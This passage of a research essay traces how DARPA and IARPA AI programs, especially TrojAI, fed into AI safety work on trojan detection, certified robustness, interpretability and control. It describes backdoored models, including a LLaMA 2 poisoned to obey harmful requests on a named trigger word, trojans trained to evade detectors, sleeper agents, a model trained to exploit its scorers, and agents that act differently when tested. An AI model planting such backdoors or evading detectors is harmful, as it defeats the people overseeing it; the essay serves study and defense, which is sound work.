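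| Cohen and colleagues | February 2019 | Bosch Center for AI |

Seven of the nine papers name a funder, but only one, the extended network dissection paper, names any of the four programs. It appeared seven months after the original and lists the same sponsors plus DARPA's program. The MIT group already had eight sources of support, including its own university. DARPA's program very probably allowed the group to do more, but network dissection would very likely have continued without it.

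The military as a whole funded much more of this research than its four AI programs did. Four of the seven papers acknowledge Defense Department money, as many as acknowledge the NSF. In three of those four, the money came through channels other than the four programs, such as a fellowship for an established professor or DARPA's award for young faculty. These awards support a person, so the recipient has more say over the subject than a researcher who has agreed to meet a program's milestones. DARPA helped pay for LIME, through a semiconductor research program, before it designed Explainable AI.

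Acknowledgments list a paper's sponsors but not how much each contributed, so a fellowship for one student looks the same as a grant that paid for the whole project. They also leave out what a university or company spends on its own staff. They can still show that a paper had other sponsors, as most of these papers did.

### Ideas that were older than the programs

Existing research influenced DARPA's Explainable AI program before the program influenced researchers. Its managers recalled in 2021 that the agency had spent a year surveying researchers before it published its call for proposals. Gunning and Aha name promising work of the time that shaped the program's three strategies, including methods for visualizing a network's layers, Bayesian rule lists, and LIME, which was the model for the strategy of explaining a black box by experimenting on it.

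Even the program's most distinctive requirement, that teams test explanations on people, had precedents. Ribeiro and colleagues reported three such experiments in February 2016, six months before DARPA's call. In one, they trained a classifier to sort messages by topic. It scored 94.0% on its test set but 57.3% on a new collection of texts about religion. A second version, trained without many of the misleading words, scored worse on the original test (88.6%) and better on the new texts (69.0%). Test accuracy alone would have favored the first version, but ordinary online workers who saw explanations of both usually picked the second.

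In another experiment, online workers who knew nothing about machine learning read explanations of the worse classifier's answers and marked words that it should ignore. After three rounds, each taking 3.6 minutes per person, the classifier did much better on the religious texts. This is very close to DARPA's later goal of letting users correct a system's mistakes.

The third experiment used the classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow, which Gunning later liked to cite. Ribeiro and colleagues had deliberately trained it badly, on 20 photographs, and showed its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Before seeing explanations, 10 of them trusted it and 12 mentioned snow as a feature it might be using. Afterward, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The group was small, but the explanations reduced trust in a bad classifier, which was the kind of result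 DARPA wanted.

*Grad-CAM* likewise reported studies with people, and it gave an example of correcting a biased classifier. Its saliency maps showed that a classifier trained to tell doctors from nurses relied on faces and hairstyles, so it had learned a gender stereotype. After the researchers balanced the training photographs and retrained the classifier, it relied on features such as white coats and stethoscopes.

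DARPA therefore contributed mostly scale and discipline to the testing of explanations. Its teams ran studies with thousands of participants, and every study went through two ethics reviews. The program's managers said afterward that teams combining computer scientists with psychologists or similar specialists did best. Without the program, researchers would probably still have run user studies, but fewer and weaker ones.

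Trojan research also began before TrojAI. BadNets, the best-known early paper on planting a trojan through training data, first appeared in 2017, two years before IARPA's call. In May 2018, other researchers published a method for removing trojans by pruning, and in February 2019, a defense that checks inputs. Neural Cleanse also came out before the program started.

Some of these early authors later joined the program. Shiqing Ma, a performer at the University of Massachusetts, co-wrote a 2018 paper on trojan attacks. Panagiota Kiourti, a performer at Boston University, was the lead author of the 2019 paper on trojans in reinforcement-learning agents, four years before TrojAI held a round on such agents. Funding these researchers made sense, since a team that already knows the subject can start at once. But it raises a in the formula, because people who were working on trojans before IARPA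 paid them would probably have written at least some of the same papers.

GARD came later still. Adversarial training, certified defenses and randomized smoothing were all public by the month DARPA issued its call. DARPA suggested measuring new defenses against adversarial training, which Madry and colleagues had developed with money from the NSF, Google and the Sloan Foundation. Under the strongest attack they tried, their network kept 89.3% accuracy on handwritten digits and 45.8% on small color photographs, which they called "still far from satisfactory". GARD's teams therefore started with a clear problem that researchers had already identified.

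### Two proofs in one season

The early certified defenses come close to a natural experiment, because two teams with different sponsors solved much the same problem at about the same time. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, by Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, reports that Wong and Kolter independently developed another method, which appeared shortly after the first version of the paper. Wong and Kolter had DARPA's faculty award. The follow-up by Raghunathan and colleagues lists funding from the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy, which became interested in AI because they worried about catastrophe.

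Both teams trained networks to read handwritten digits and then proved a limit on the share of digits an attacker could make the network misread by changing each pixel by up to a tenth of its range. On small networks of the same design, Raghunathan and colleagues proved a limit of 35%, and Wong and Kolter proved one of 26%. Each method was nearly useless on the other team's network, where the proven limits were 93% and 99%. Wong and Kolter's method also worked on deeper networks, and they reported a limit of 5.8% on a larger network of their own.

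Wong and Kolter then supplied a network for the comparison in a follow-up paper by Raghunathan and colleagues, who thanked them both. That paper tightened the limit on errors to 20% for both small networks. It also certified a limit of 18% for a network trained without proofs in mind, where a strong attack caused errors on 9% of digits. The linear method underlying Wong and Kolter's work could prove nothing about that network.

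If DARPA had not funded Wong and Kolter, the field would still have had a certified defense that winter, though for a while a weaker one. The same holds if the philanthropists had not funded the other team. Kolter's later work also supports this point. DARPA funded him in 2017, and in 2019 he co-wrote the randomized smoothing paper, on the same subject, with a student funded by Bosch.

Several groups also worked on randomized smoothing. Cohen and colleagues credit two earlier groups with similar guarantees and describe their contribution as a guarantee with the largest radius the method allows. When several groups are close to a result, one funder's money mainly affects which group reaches it first. Getting a result a year earlier can speed up the work that depends on it, but that is worth much less than the result itself.

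### Work by people the programs did not pay

In 2021, the managers of DARPA's Explainable AI program wrote that it had certainly been a catalyst for research inside and outside the program, but they were judging their own work and gave no figures for the outside research. In 2019, Gunning and Aha noted a run of recent workshops on explanation at the main conferences on machine learning, AI and human-computer interaction. They linked the subject's growth to the growing use of opaque models, which is the more obvious cause. Deep learning was spreading quickly through medicine, finance and the law, and people in those fields would have wanted reasons for a machine's decisions without DARPA's program.

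A rising count of papers on explainable AI would be poor evidence of the program's influence, because nearly everything connected with neural networks grew in those years, including subjects that DARPA ignored. It would be better to compare research on explainable AI with research on a similar subject that had no program, such as the leakage of private training data, which GARD excluded. If both grew at the same pace, DARPA could claim little credit for the growth in explainable AI.

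Use of a program's products is stronger evidence, because a researcher who builds on a dataset has relied on something that would not exist otherwise. TrojAI's public leaderboard and datasets were meant to encourage such use. In 2020 its testers also published a free tool for planting trojans, so that outsiders could build their own test models. Some outsiders used the datasets, but fewer took part than Reese and colleagues had hoped.

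The design of the contest may explain part of this. Outsiders who wanted a place on the leaderboard had to package a detector for NIST to run, with no contract to fund the work. A professor could write a paper using the public models with much less trouble. Safety groups later ran their own trojan contests, which suggests that some people who did not enter IARPA's were interested in the subject.

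Much of the recent outside work on trojans had other causes. The 2024 and 2025 studies that Reese and colleagues cite cover trojans planted through the human feedback that trains chat assistants, through a model's step-by-step reasoning and through the stored memories of AI agents. New products made these attacks urgent. *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2024, grew out of concern about AI systems that deceive their trainers. TrojAI may have made methods and vocabulary for such work easier to find, but showing this would require tracing particular borrowings.

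### Budgets

The programs spent more on these subjects than the philanthropists did at the time. At the rates Gunning quoted to applicants in 2016, the eleven Explainable AI teams would have cost between $35 million and $88 million over four years, not counting the psychology team and the evaluator. HRL's contract in Assured Autonomy was worth up to $12.6 million, and the Pentagon asked for $10 million for GARD for a single year late in the program.

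In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, awarded about $7 million to 37 projects, an average of about $190,000 each. It was then the largest round of grants for AI safety. At Gunning's lowest rate, an Explainable AI team would have received about $800,000 in a single year, about four times as much.

The timing of the funding matters as well as its size. The institute made its grants in the year DARPA was formulating Explainable AI, five years before GARD's teams started. One of the grants helped pay for work on certified defenses when the subject was new and a small grant could make a difference. DARPA's larger sums came once the subject had many researchers and several other sponsors. Early funding probably does more per dollar to start a line of research, but a large program can do things that no small grant can cover.

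TrojAI's models are the clearest example of work that a program caused. The testers made about 47,500, including those left out of the rounds. Professors get little credit for making thousands of slightly different traffic-sign classifiers, and no foundation was offering to fund it. Without IARPA, researchers would almost certainly have kept testing detectors on their own small collections of models, where a method can easily look better than it is by accident. GARD's testbed met a similar need.

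### Steering and support

Historians of physics have argued over a similar question about the Cold War, when the armed forces paid for much of American physics. Paul Forman (1987), in *Behind Quantum Electronics*, argued that military money changed the content of the science. In his account, physicists believed they were using the military to pay for the research they wanted, but their work had turned toward techniques and devices the military could use. Daniel Kevles (1990), in *Cold War and Hot Physics*, objected that this assumes a natural course for physics from which the money diverted it. He held that physics has no such course and is whatever physicists do, and that their work in those years was varied and fruitful.

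Kevles's objection is a good warning for anyone who wants to say what AI research "would have been". It does not prevent a narrower question, which is whether researchers changed subject when the sponsor did. TrojAI allows a rough test, because each round had a date and a type of model:

| Type of model | First round | Papers by TrojAI's teams |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifiers | 2021 | PICCOLO and a study of how trojans distort a model's attention (2022) |
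| Object detectors | 2022 | DJANGO (2023) and ODSCAN (2024) |
| Reinforcement-learning agents | 2023 | BIRD (2023) and a study of trojan signatures (2024) |
| Language models | April 2024 | Studies of memorized text (2024) and of pattern recognition (2025) |

The papers usually followed the rounds by about a year. Reese and colleagues add that moving to a new type of model took significant work, so the teams moved despite having a reason not to. The programs therefore appear to have steered the research. The evidence for this is weakest for language models, because almost everybody in the field was turning to them by 2024, and strongest for object detectors, which had no comparable wave of interest. The order could also be reversed, as in Kiourti's early paper, where a later performer chose a subject before the sponsor did.

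The 55 papers on other subjects suggest that the program supported researchers' own interests. A team that had to meet IARPA's targets for trojan detection still published on Gaussian processes and compiled code. Mahoney's papers show both this support and the program's influence on what researchers studied. Only one is about planted behavior, a 2020 method that applies his group's mathematics to the sponsor's problem by detecting hidden malware from a network's response to noise. The other 18 appear to continue his existing theoretical interests. Part of the program's money may therefore have worked like an ordinary research grant.

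The agency steered research more strongly where it wrote the requirement into the contract. Few computer scientists would have recruited thousands of people to judge explanations just to publish another paper. Those studies also suited the agency because its operators have to decide when to rely on a machine. This fits the pattern Forman described, though here the sponsor's preference for realistic tests probably improved the science.

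Economists have studied the same question with larger samples. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen, 2019) used changes in defense budgets across rich countries to estimate how government research funding affects private research. It found that companies responded by spending more of their own money on research. If the same holds in universities, the displaced term in the formula is small. But displacement is a more serious possibility in universities, because a company can hire more engineers when a contract arrives, while a professor has fixed hours and a limited supply of doctoral students.

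*Opening Up Military Innovation* (Sabrina Howell, Jason Rathje and colleagues, 2021) came closer to the steering question. It compared small companies that narrowly won US Air Force research awards with those that narrowly lost. In conventional competitions the Air Force specified what it wanted, and in open ones companies proposed their own ideas. Winning an open competition led to more private investment and more patents. Winning a conventional one did not, and mainly made a company more likely to win another conventional award.

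The four AI programs fall somewhere between these two designs. The agencies chose the problem and the tests, and the teams chose the method. If the Air Force result carries over to universities, looser specifications would have increased the programs' effect on research at large, but then nobody would have built 47,500 models to a common standard.

The same method would work for the AI programs. Assured Autonomy alone drew 34 bids, and DARPA and IARPA know which teams they turned away and how the reviewers ranked them. If the teams that narrowly missed funding went on to publish nearly as much on verification, robustness or trojans as those that narrowly won it, then a large share of the papers would have appeared anyway.

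## What AI safety research took over

Judging by citations, reused models and names that appear in both places, AI safety researchers took more from TrojAI than from DARPA's three programs. Such links are better evidence of influence than similar work, because two groups can reach the same idea separately. Outsiders can adopt a research program's definition of a problem, reuse its data, run its software, copy its way of testing or hire its researchers. AI safety researchers mostly took a way of testing, in which someone plants a flaw in a network and keeps it secret while other people try to find it.

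### The Trojan Detection Challenge

In 2022, a group that included Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, ran a trojan contest at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, with prize money from Open Philanthropy. In *The Trojan Detection Challenge*, Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023) wrote that the TrojAI contest had "pushed the boundaries of trojan detection" but that nobody yet knew how hard detection was. Detectors often scored above 0.9 on existing attacks, but the people who designed those attacks had mostly not tried to hide them from a detector, and Goldwasser and colleagues had shown that a determined attacker might be able to do so.

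The organizers kept the core of IARPA's design. They trained a large collection of networks, half of them with trojans, released some with labels, and asked entrants to say which of the others had trojans. Many of TrojAI's early rounds used simple attacks, but the challenge's trojans were meant to be hard to find. The organizers trained each trojan into a clean network while penalizing differences from clean networks. They added tasks in which entrants had to name the label that a trojan forces and outline its trigger. Entrants could also act as attackers, planting 200 trojans that each worked more than 97% of the time and trying to get them past existing detectors.

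Taking part was easier than in TrojAI. Entrants could download the test networks, with only the labels withheld, and did not have to package software for a government server. This probably helps to explain why 193 teams joined and 70 submitted entries, though the prizes must have helped too. Their results were much better than those of Neural Cleanse, the strongest of the older methods that the organizers ran for comparison:

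| Task | Measure | Neural Cleanse | Best entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell trojaned networks from clean ones | ROC-AUC | 0.74 | 0.9998 |
| Name the label a trojan forces | Accuracy | 56% | 99% |
| Outline the trigger | Overlap with the real trigger (IoU) | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| Final round: detect another team's evasive trojans | ROC-AUC | 0.60 | 1.00 |

The attackers also did well. The organizers' best detector scored 0.94 against ordinary trojans and only 0.49 against the most evasive ones. Part of that success came from a flaw in the scoring, which rewarded teams for pushing two fixed detectors below 0.5. A detector that scores below 0.5 usually ranks trojaned networks below clean ones, so reversing its scores makes it useful again. The third detector, which the organizers retrained on each team's trojans, did fall to chance.

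For the final round, the organizers used one team's evasive trojans, and two teams detected them perfectly. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that a new detector may catch a trojan that evades every existing one. That is encouraging, but the round used only small networks that read handwritten digits, and its results are little evidence about the cryptographic trojans of Goldwasser and colleagues.

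The challenge drew people and methods from TrojAI as well as the design. Di Tang and Zihao Wang of Indiana University were TrojAI performers and co-wrote the report on the challenge. A team under Tang's name made the most evasive trojans and shared first place in the final round. A Purdue and Rutgers team came second in two tasks with a method that drew on K-Arm, a fast scanner Purdue developed during TrojAI.

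*Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026), which describes a European Space Agency competition, includes a table of earlier contests. The table begins with TrojAI's 27 tasks and also lists the 2022 challenge, a 2023 contest on removing trojans, and a second Trojan Detection Challenge in 2023, which gave entrants one poisoned language model and asked them to find 1,000 triggers. By then the task had changed from determining whether a model had a trojan, as IARPA had wanted, to finding what triggered a trojan that entrants already knew was there.

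### Trojans as a test of interpretability

Planted trojans also gave safety researchers a way to check interpretability tools. Researchers cannot be sure that a tool's explanation of an ordinary network is right, but they know what the tool should find in a network where they have planted a trojan.

*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) used this idea to compare nine tools on an image classifier with 12 trojans. Each tool produced pictures meant to reveal a trigger, and people picked the trigger from eight options. The test had 1,000 participants, 100 for each tool and 100 who saw the output of all nine. With the best tool, people picked the right trigger 49% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing.

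Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, report on a contest to beat that record, held at a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. One entry came from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, a TrojAI test partner, and all four of its developers belonged to the program's test and evaluation team. Their method, Feature Embeddings Using Diffusion (FEUD), works in three steps:

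1. Search for a patch that makes the network give the target label, as in trigger inversion, with a penalty for patches that merely resemble the target.
2. Have a model that matches pictures with text describe the patch in words.
3. Give the patch and the description to a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, which redraws the patch as a realistic picture.

Reese and colleagues list the share of participants who recognized each trigger from FEUD's pictures. The averages are calculated from their figures:

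| Kind of trigger | Recognition of each trigger | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Patch pasted on the image | Clownfish 92%, smiley 82%, green star 45%, strawberry 17% | 59% |
| Object in the scene | Sandwich 88%, fork 85%, donut 76%, apple 3% | 63% |
| Style of the whole image | Jellybeans 27%, jaguar 13%, elephant skin 5%, wood grain 5% | 12.5% |

FEUD had the second-highest average among the competitors, about 45% over all 12 triggers. That is below the older record of 49%, which the winning entry, by Yun's team, beat. Reese and colleagues attribute FEUD's weak spots to its having been designed for patches, but it did about as well with objects. It failed only on the styles, where its pictures were no more help than guessing. The captions suggest that it found the target label there instead of the trigger. For the jaguar style, which makes the network output "vizsla", a breed of dog, FEUD's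 caption described a dog standing in the grass.

The network also contained four secret trojans triggered by objects. FEUD's team identified the spoon, the chair and the potted plant but mistook the carrot for a basket. Two other teams identified all four. The chair trojan worked only 17.6% of the time, but four of the five teams that guessed still identified it, so a trojan can sometimes be found even if it usually fails.

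Casper and colleagues reasonably call the method a basic sanity check, since real flaws need not resemble trojans. A tool that cannot find a planted trigger, such as a spoon, is unlikely to find an unintended goal, but it may still miss such a goal even if it passes the test.

### What TrojAI borrowed

Near its end, TrojAI adopted methods and a model from AI safety research. The model was a version of LLaMA 2 from a language-model contest at the same 2024 conference. Researchers at ETH Zurich had poisoned it through its human-feedback training so that it complied with harmful requests when a prompt ended with "CalatheaOrnata". When TrojAI's testers asked it for help robbing a bank, it refused without the trigger and agreed when the trigger was added. They then examined the model's attention scores, which govern how much each earlier word influences the next one, and found that the answer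 drew heavily on the trigger. They tested only one prompt, and nobody could repeat the test on a suspect model without knowing its trigger.

The Software Engineering Institute tried sparse autoencoders, which Anthropic and others had popularized as a way to separate a network's activity into readable features. The team used two question-answering models, one clean and one with a trojan triggered by the word "playfully". They trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on each of the 12 layers and found some features that seemed to represent ideas such as quantity or music. Then they compared the features active on neutral words, such as "2024" or "Pittsburgh", in passages with and without the trigger. A trojan feature should reduce the overlap between the two sets, measured as intersection over union (IoU), in the trojaned model but not in the clean one.

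The overlap fell in several layers of the trojaned model. But it also fell when the team compared harmless passages with one another, including some with the decoy word "talkative", so they could not conclude that any feature represented the trojan. The experiment's design may have been partly responsible, because a feature active only on the trigger itself would not show up on a neutral word elsewhere in the passage.

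A later study, *LLM Forensics* (2026), got better results from a more direct comparison. It examined language models that switch from English to French or German when a prompt contains a fixed trigger. Comparing triggered prompts with controls revealed features that separated the two almost perfectly. Some of these features only detected the trigger, and changing them did not necessarily change the output. Removing others, further along the path from trigger to response, could suppress the switch.

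TrojAI's other experiment, with linear probes, went much better. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a network's activations. The institute's team ran prompts through poisoned language models and recorded x, the list of activations at the last word, after each layer. They then calculated

d = (average x when the trojan is active) − (average x when it is not)

score = d · x

The dot means the probe multiplies corresponding numbers in the two lists and adds the results. A high score means the new prompt resembles those that set off the trojan. The team repeated the test with the trigger's last word added to the clean prompts, so that the probe couldn't succeed just by recognizing that word.

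Across 40 models with trojans, probes at each model's best layer had an average ROC-AUC of 0.935. The scores depended mainly on how closely the trojan's response followed the trigger in training. The average was 0.998 when the response came directly after the trigger and 0.865 when it could come anywhere later. Most probes had nearly reached their best performance after the fourth layer, so the trojan's signal appears early in the model.

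These probes detect a trojan in action, and the team needed the trigger to build them, so they are useful for studying trojans but not for inspecting a purchased model. Safety researchers have found a partial way around this. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports work on sleeper-agent models in which probes scored above 0.99, even when the researchers built them from generic contrasting examples without the trigger.

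### Hidden behavior after *Sleeper Agents*

Work on hidden behavior in language models now often starts from Hubinger and colleagues' *Sleeper Agents* instead of TrojAI. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of agents that secretly misuse their software tools, begins its review of earlier work with *Sleeper Agents*, then covers models that misbehave when they see news headlines from after their training. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) also introduces the danger through *Sleeper Agents*, and contrasts it with older backdoors triggered by odd strings of text.

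Some later scanners resemble TrojAI's. Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack, from 2026, relies on a poisoned model having memorized its trigger, so that the trigger appears when the model generates text freely. The poisoned models in TrojAI's first language-model round had the same weakness, and Purdue's BAIT relied on a memorized response. The resemblance does not show that later scanners borrowed from TrojAI, because researchers already knew that language models memorize training text.

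*Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that Microsoft's scanner caught 36 of 41 models with fixed responses and raised no false alarm on 13 clean ones. As in TrojAI's rounds, there were too few clean models to measure the false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would pass 13 in a row about a quarter of the time (0.9¹³ = 0.25).

The method also has trouble when the trigger is an idea instead of a phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model that misbehaves when a user sounds obsessed with a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 short texts that the model wrote without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and it was an ordinary question about a Harry Potter title that would not have set the backdoor off. This test is harsh on Microsoft's scanner because a mood has no exact wording to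 memorize, but Reese and colleagues considered this kind of trigger out of reach for traditional detection.

Audits for hidden objectives go further because they don't depend on a trigger. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to exploit errors in the systems that score its answers, then asked four teams to find the objective without telling them what it was. Three teams found it. They searched the training data, questioned the model and studied its features with sparse autoencoders. The test was blind, like TrojAI's tests on hidden models, but the teams did not use weight analysis or trigger inversion.

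### What safety researchers left behind

Weight analysis did very well in the 2022 challenge. A team from the trading company Exness won the detection task with much the same method as several TrojAI teams. Mazeika and colleagues saw this as good news for defenders because it suggests that attackers struggle to plant a trojan without greatly changing the weights.

The method has carried over poorly to language models, partly because it needs a large labeled collection of similar models. The challenge's 8,000 networks took up a little over 60 gigabytes. A language model with seven billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so 8,000 of them would take up 112 terabytes, and training them would cost far more than storing them. The method's accuracy also falls as models grow. Most of the recent work described above instead examines a model's activations or output, which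 a researcher can do with one or two models.

Safety researchers made little use of Explainable AI's user studies either. The trojan benchmark also recruited people, but they only had to recognize a trigger, not use an explanation to do a task. Casper and colleagues cite earlier calls for more rigorous tests of interpretability, but these came from academics outside the program. The difference arises because safety researchers mainly want an explanation that is true of the network.

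Cost also encourages researchers to replace human participants with models. The benchmark study tried using CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, as a cheap replacement for participants, but people did better. In the Harry Potter study, a language model, Claude Opus 4.7, judged which of the 512 texts were relevant, which is a reasonable use of an AI judge because the task is easy. Only a study with people can show whether reading an explanation helps a person make a better decision.

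GARD's tools had even less influence on safety research. Armory tests defenses for image and audio systems, but most safety researchers had moved on to text. Safety researchers commonly test defenses against attackers who adapt to them, but this was already common practice in computer security before GARD.

### Two lines of interpretability research

The origins of mechanistic interpretability are disputed. Much of the work that safety researchers cite came from Chris Olah and others at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Casper, who organized the 2024 contest, has argued that interpretability researchers in the safety community worked apart from the academic field and sometimes reinvented or renamed its ideas. Sparse autoencoders, for example, build on sparse coding, which neuroscientists were working on in the 1990s.

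If this is right, DARPA's program had little to do with the companies' line of work. But network dissection did lead to later work in safety research. Casper and colleagues cite a 2021 method that describes a network's units in plain language, and two of its developers, David Bau and Antonio Torralba, had helped create network dissection. The same paper also cites Olah's 2017 work on picturing what a unit responds to, which one of the contest entries builds on. The contest therefore drew on both lines of work, one from a university group that DARPA had partly funded and the other from Google.

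Both lines of research also encountered a gap between detection and control. Bau and colleagues had to delete units to find out whether the network used them, and *LLM Forensics* reports the same gap in language models. This may be independent rediscovery, which would support Casper's complaint.

### Proofs, safety cases and people

The assurance cases in DARPA's Assured Autonomy program resemble the safety cases that AI companies now write, but both derive from older practice. British regulators have long required safety cases from operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms, so AI companies could have learned the form without DARPA.

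The connection with proposals for guaranteed safety is closer. Sanjit Seshia, one of the Berkeley professors behind VerifAI, co-wrote a 2024 proposal for "guaranteed safe AI" with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and others. Under the proposal, developers would supply a mathematical model of the world, a definition of what counts as safe, and a verifier that proves the AI meets the definition within the model. The taxiing proof by Katz and colleagues has the same structure. Its world model is the image generator plus the aircraft's equations of motion, and its definition of safety is that the aircraft stays on the runway.

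Few researchers in the programs are known to have moved into prominent safety posts. The best-known researcher to make such a move is Zico Kolter, though his DARPA money came from a faculty award outside the four programs. He joined OpenAI's board in 2024 and became chair of its safety and security committee. Jacob Steinhardt, who worked on the rival certified defense with philanthropic support, later co-founded Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for understanding AI systems. For these two researchers, the source of funding made little difference to where they ended up. Among officials, Matheny and Alstott both went from IARPA to RAND, which does research on AI risk.

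### The government's next programs

Reese and colleagues wrote that TrojAI seemed to be ending too soon, but that other DARPA and IARPA programs would continue its work. GARD's closest successor is Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), in which DARPA aims to build an exemplary red team for battlefield AI. Researchers had mostly tested patches, data poisoning and model theft in simulations or at controlled test sites, and nobody knew how well such attacks would work on deployed systems. SABER covers attacks on military systems, which GARD had excluded. It also relies more on companies than on academics. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports a $3.9 million award to BAE Systems, and Kitware (2026), which had been on Berkeley's Explainable AI team, announced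 a two-year, $4 million contract.

Two other programs continue the work on guarantees. DARPA's AI Quantified (AIQ) program funds research on mathematical guarantees of what an AI system can and cannot do. The CLARA program, which combines machine learning with explicit logic, is smaller than Assured Autonomy. DARPA (2026) capped each award at $2 million over both phases, less than a sixth of the maximum value of HRL's contract in the older program.

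The largest change followed the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which called for a DARPA-led program on "AI interpretability, AI control systems, and adversarial robustness". DARPA developed the program, AI Forge, with the NSF and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In January 2026, eight leading AI companies and officials from more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies met to agree on the problems it would address. DARPA's resulting report, *AI Forge* (2026), sets out 15 challenges for universities.

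The report uses much more AI safety vocabulary than the earlier calls did. It discusses goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns an aim in training that leads it astray in new situations, and agents that behave differently because they know someone is testing them. One challenge is to contain AI agents on the assumption that they may not be trustworthy, including an "AI scientist" that goes rogue. None of the four older programs aimed to contain such a system. On this subject, safety research evidently influenced the government.

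Other challenges continue the older work, though DARPA does not name TrojAI or GARD. One concerns models that stay safe even if someone has poisoned part of their training data, since checking everything in a huge dataset is probably impossible. TrojAI had left out this side of the problem. Another, which Explainable AI's managers would have recognized, concerns automatic explanations that sound convincing but misdescribe the model, leading users to trust it too much.

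Some people in AI safety welcomed the program. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a post on the forum LessWrong, encouraged readers to spread the word and called the program a crucial step toward getting alignment research into government and military systems. Critics of military funding worry about this use of alignment research. According to the report, the aim is to ensure "American AI dominance" through systems as reliable as they are capable.

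AI Forge's terms differ from those of the older programs. According to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, the first projects were to last 12 months and cost at most $1.5 million each, including overhead. A university could submit one idea per round, and selected teams would pitch to a council. Universities would get access to advanced models and computing power, which professors usually lack, and were expected to release their results under open-source licenses. A year is short for research that used to get four years, but a new round about every six months lets the agencies change their questions as the technology changes.

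NIST, which ran TrojAI's tests, has started a broader AI evaluation. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reported that it would grade models on exclusive data. The practice resembles TrojAI's hidden test sets but probably comes from NIST's earlier testing, since NIST was evaluating face-recognition software on hidden data long before TrojAI.

AI Forge had few visible results by late 2026. In August, GovSignals listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published outcomes, although the first round of applications had closed. GovSignals later posted a second set of nine challenges, which added AI assurance to the existing headings of interpretability, control and robustness. One of the nine is to keep control of AI systems that carry out research and experiments on their own.
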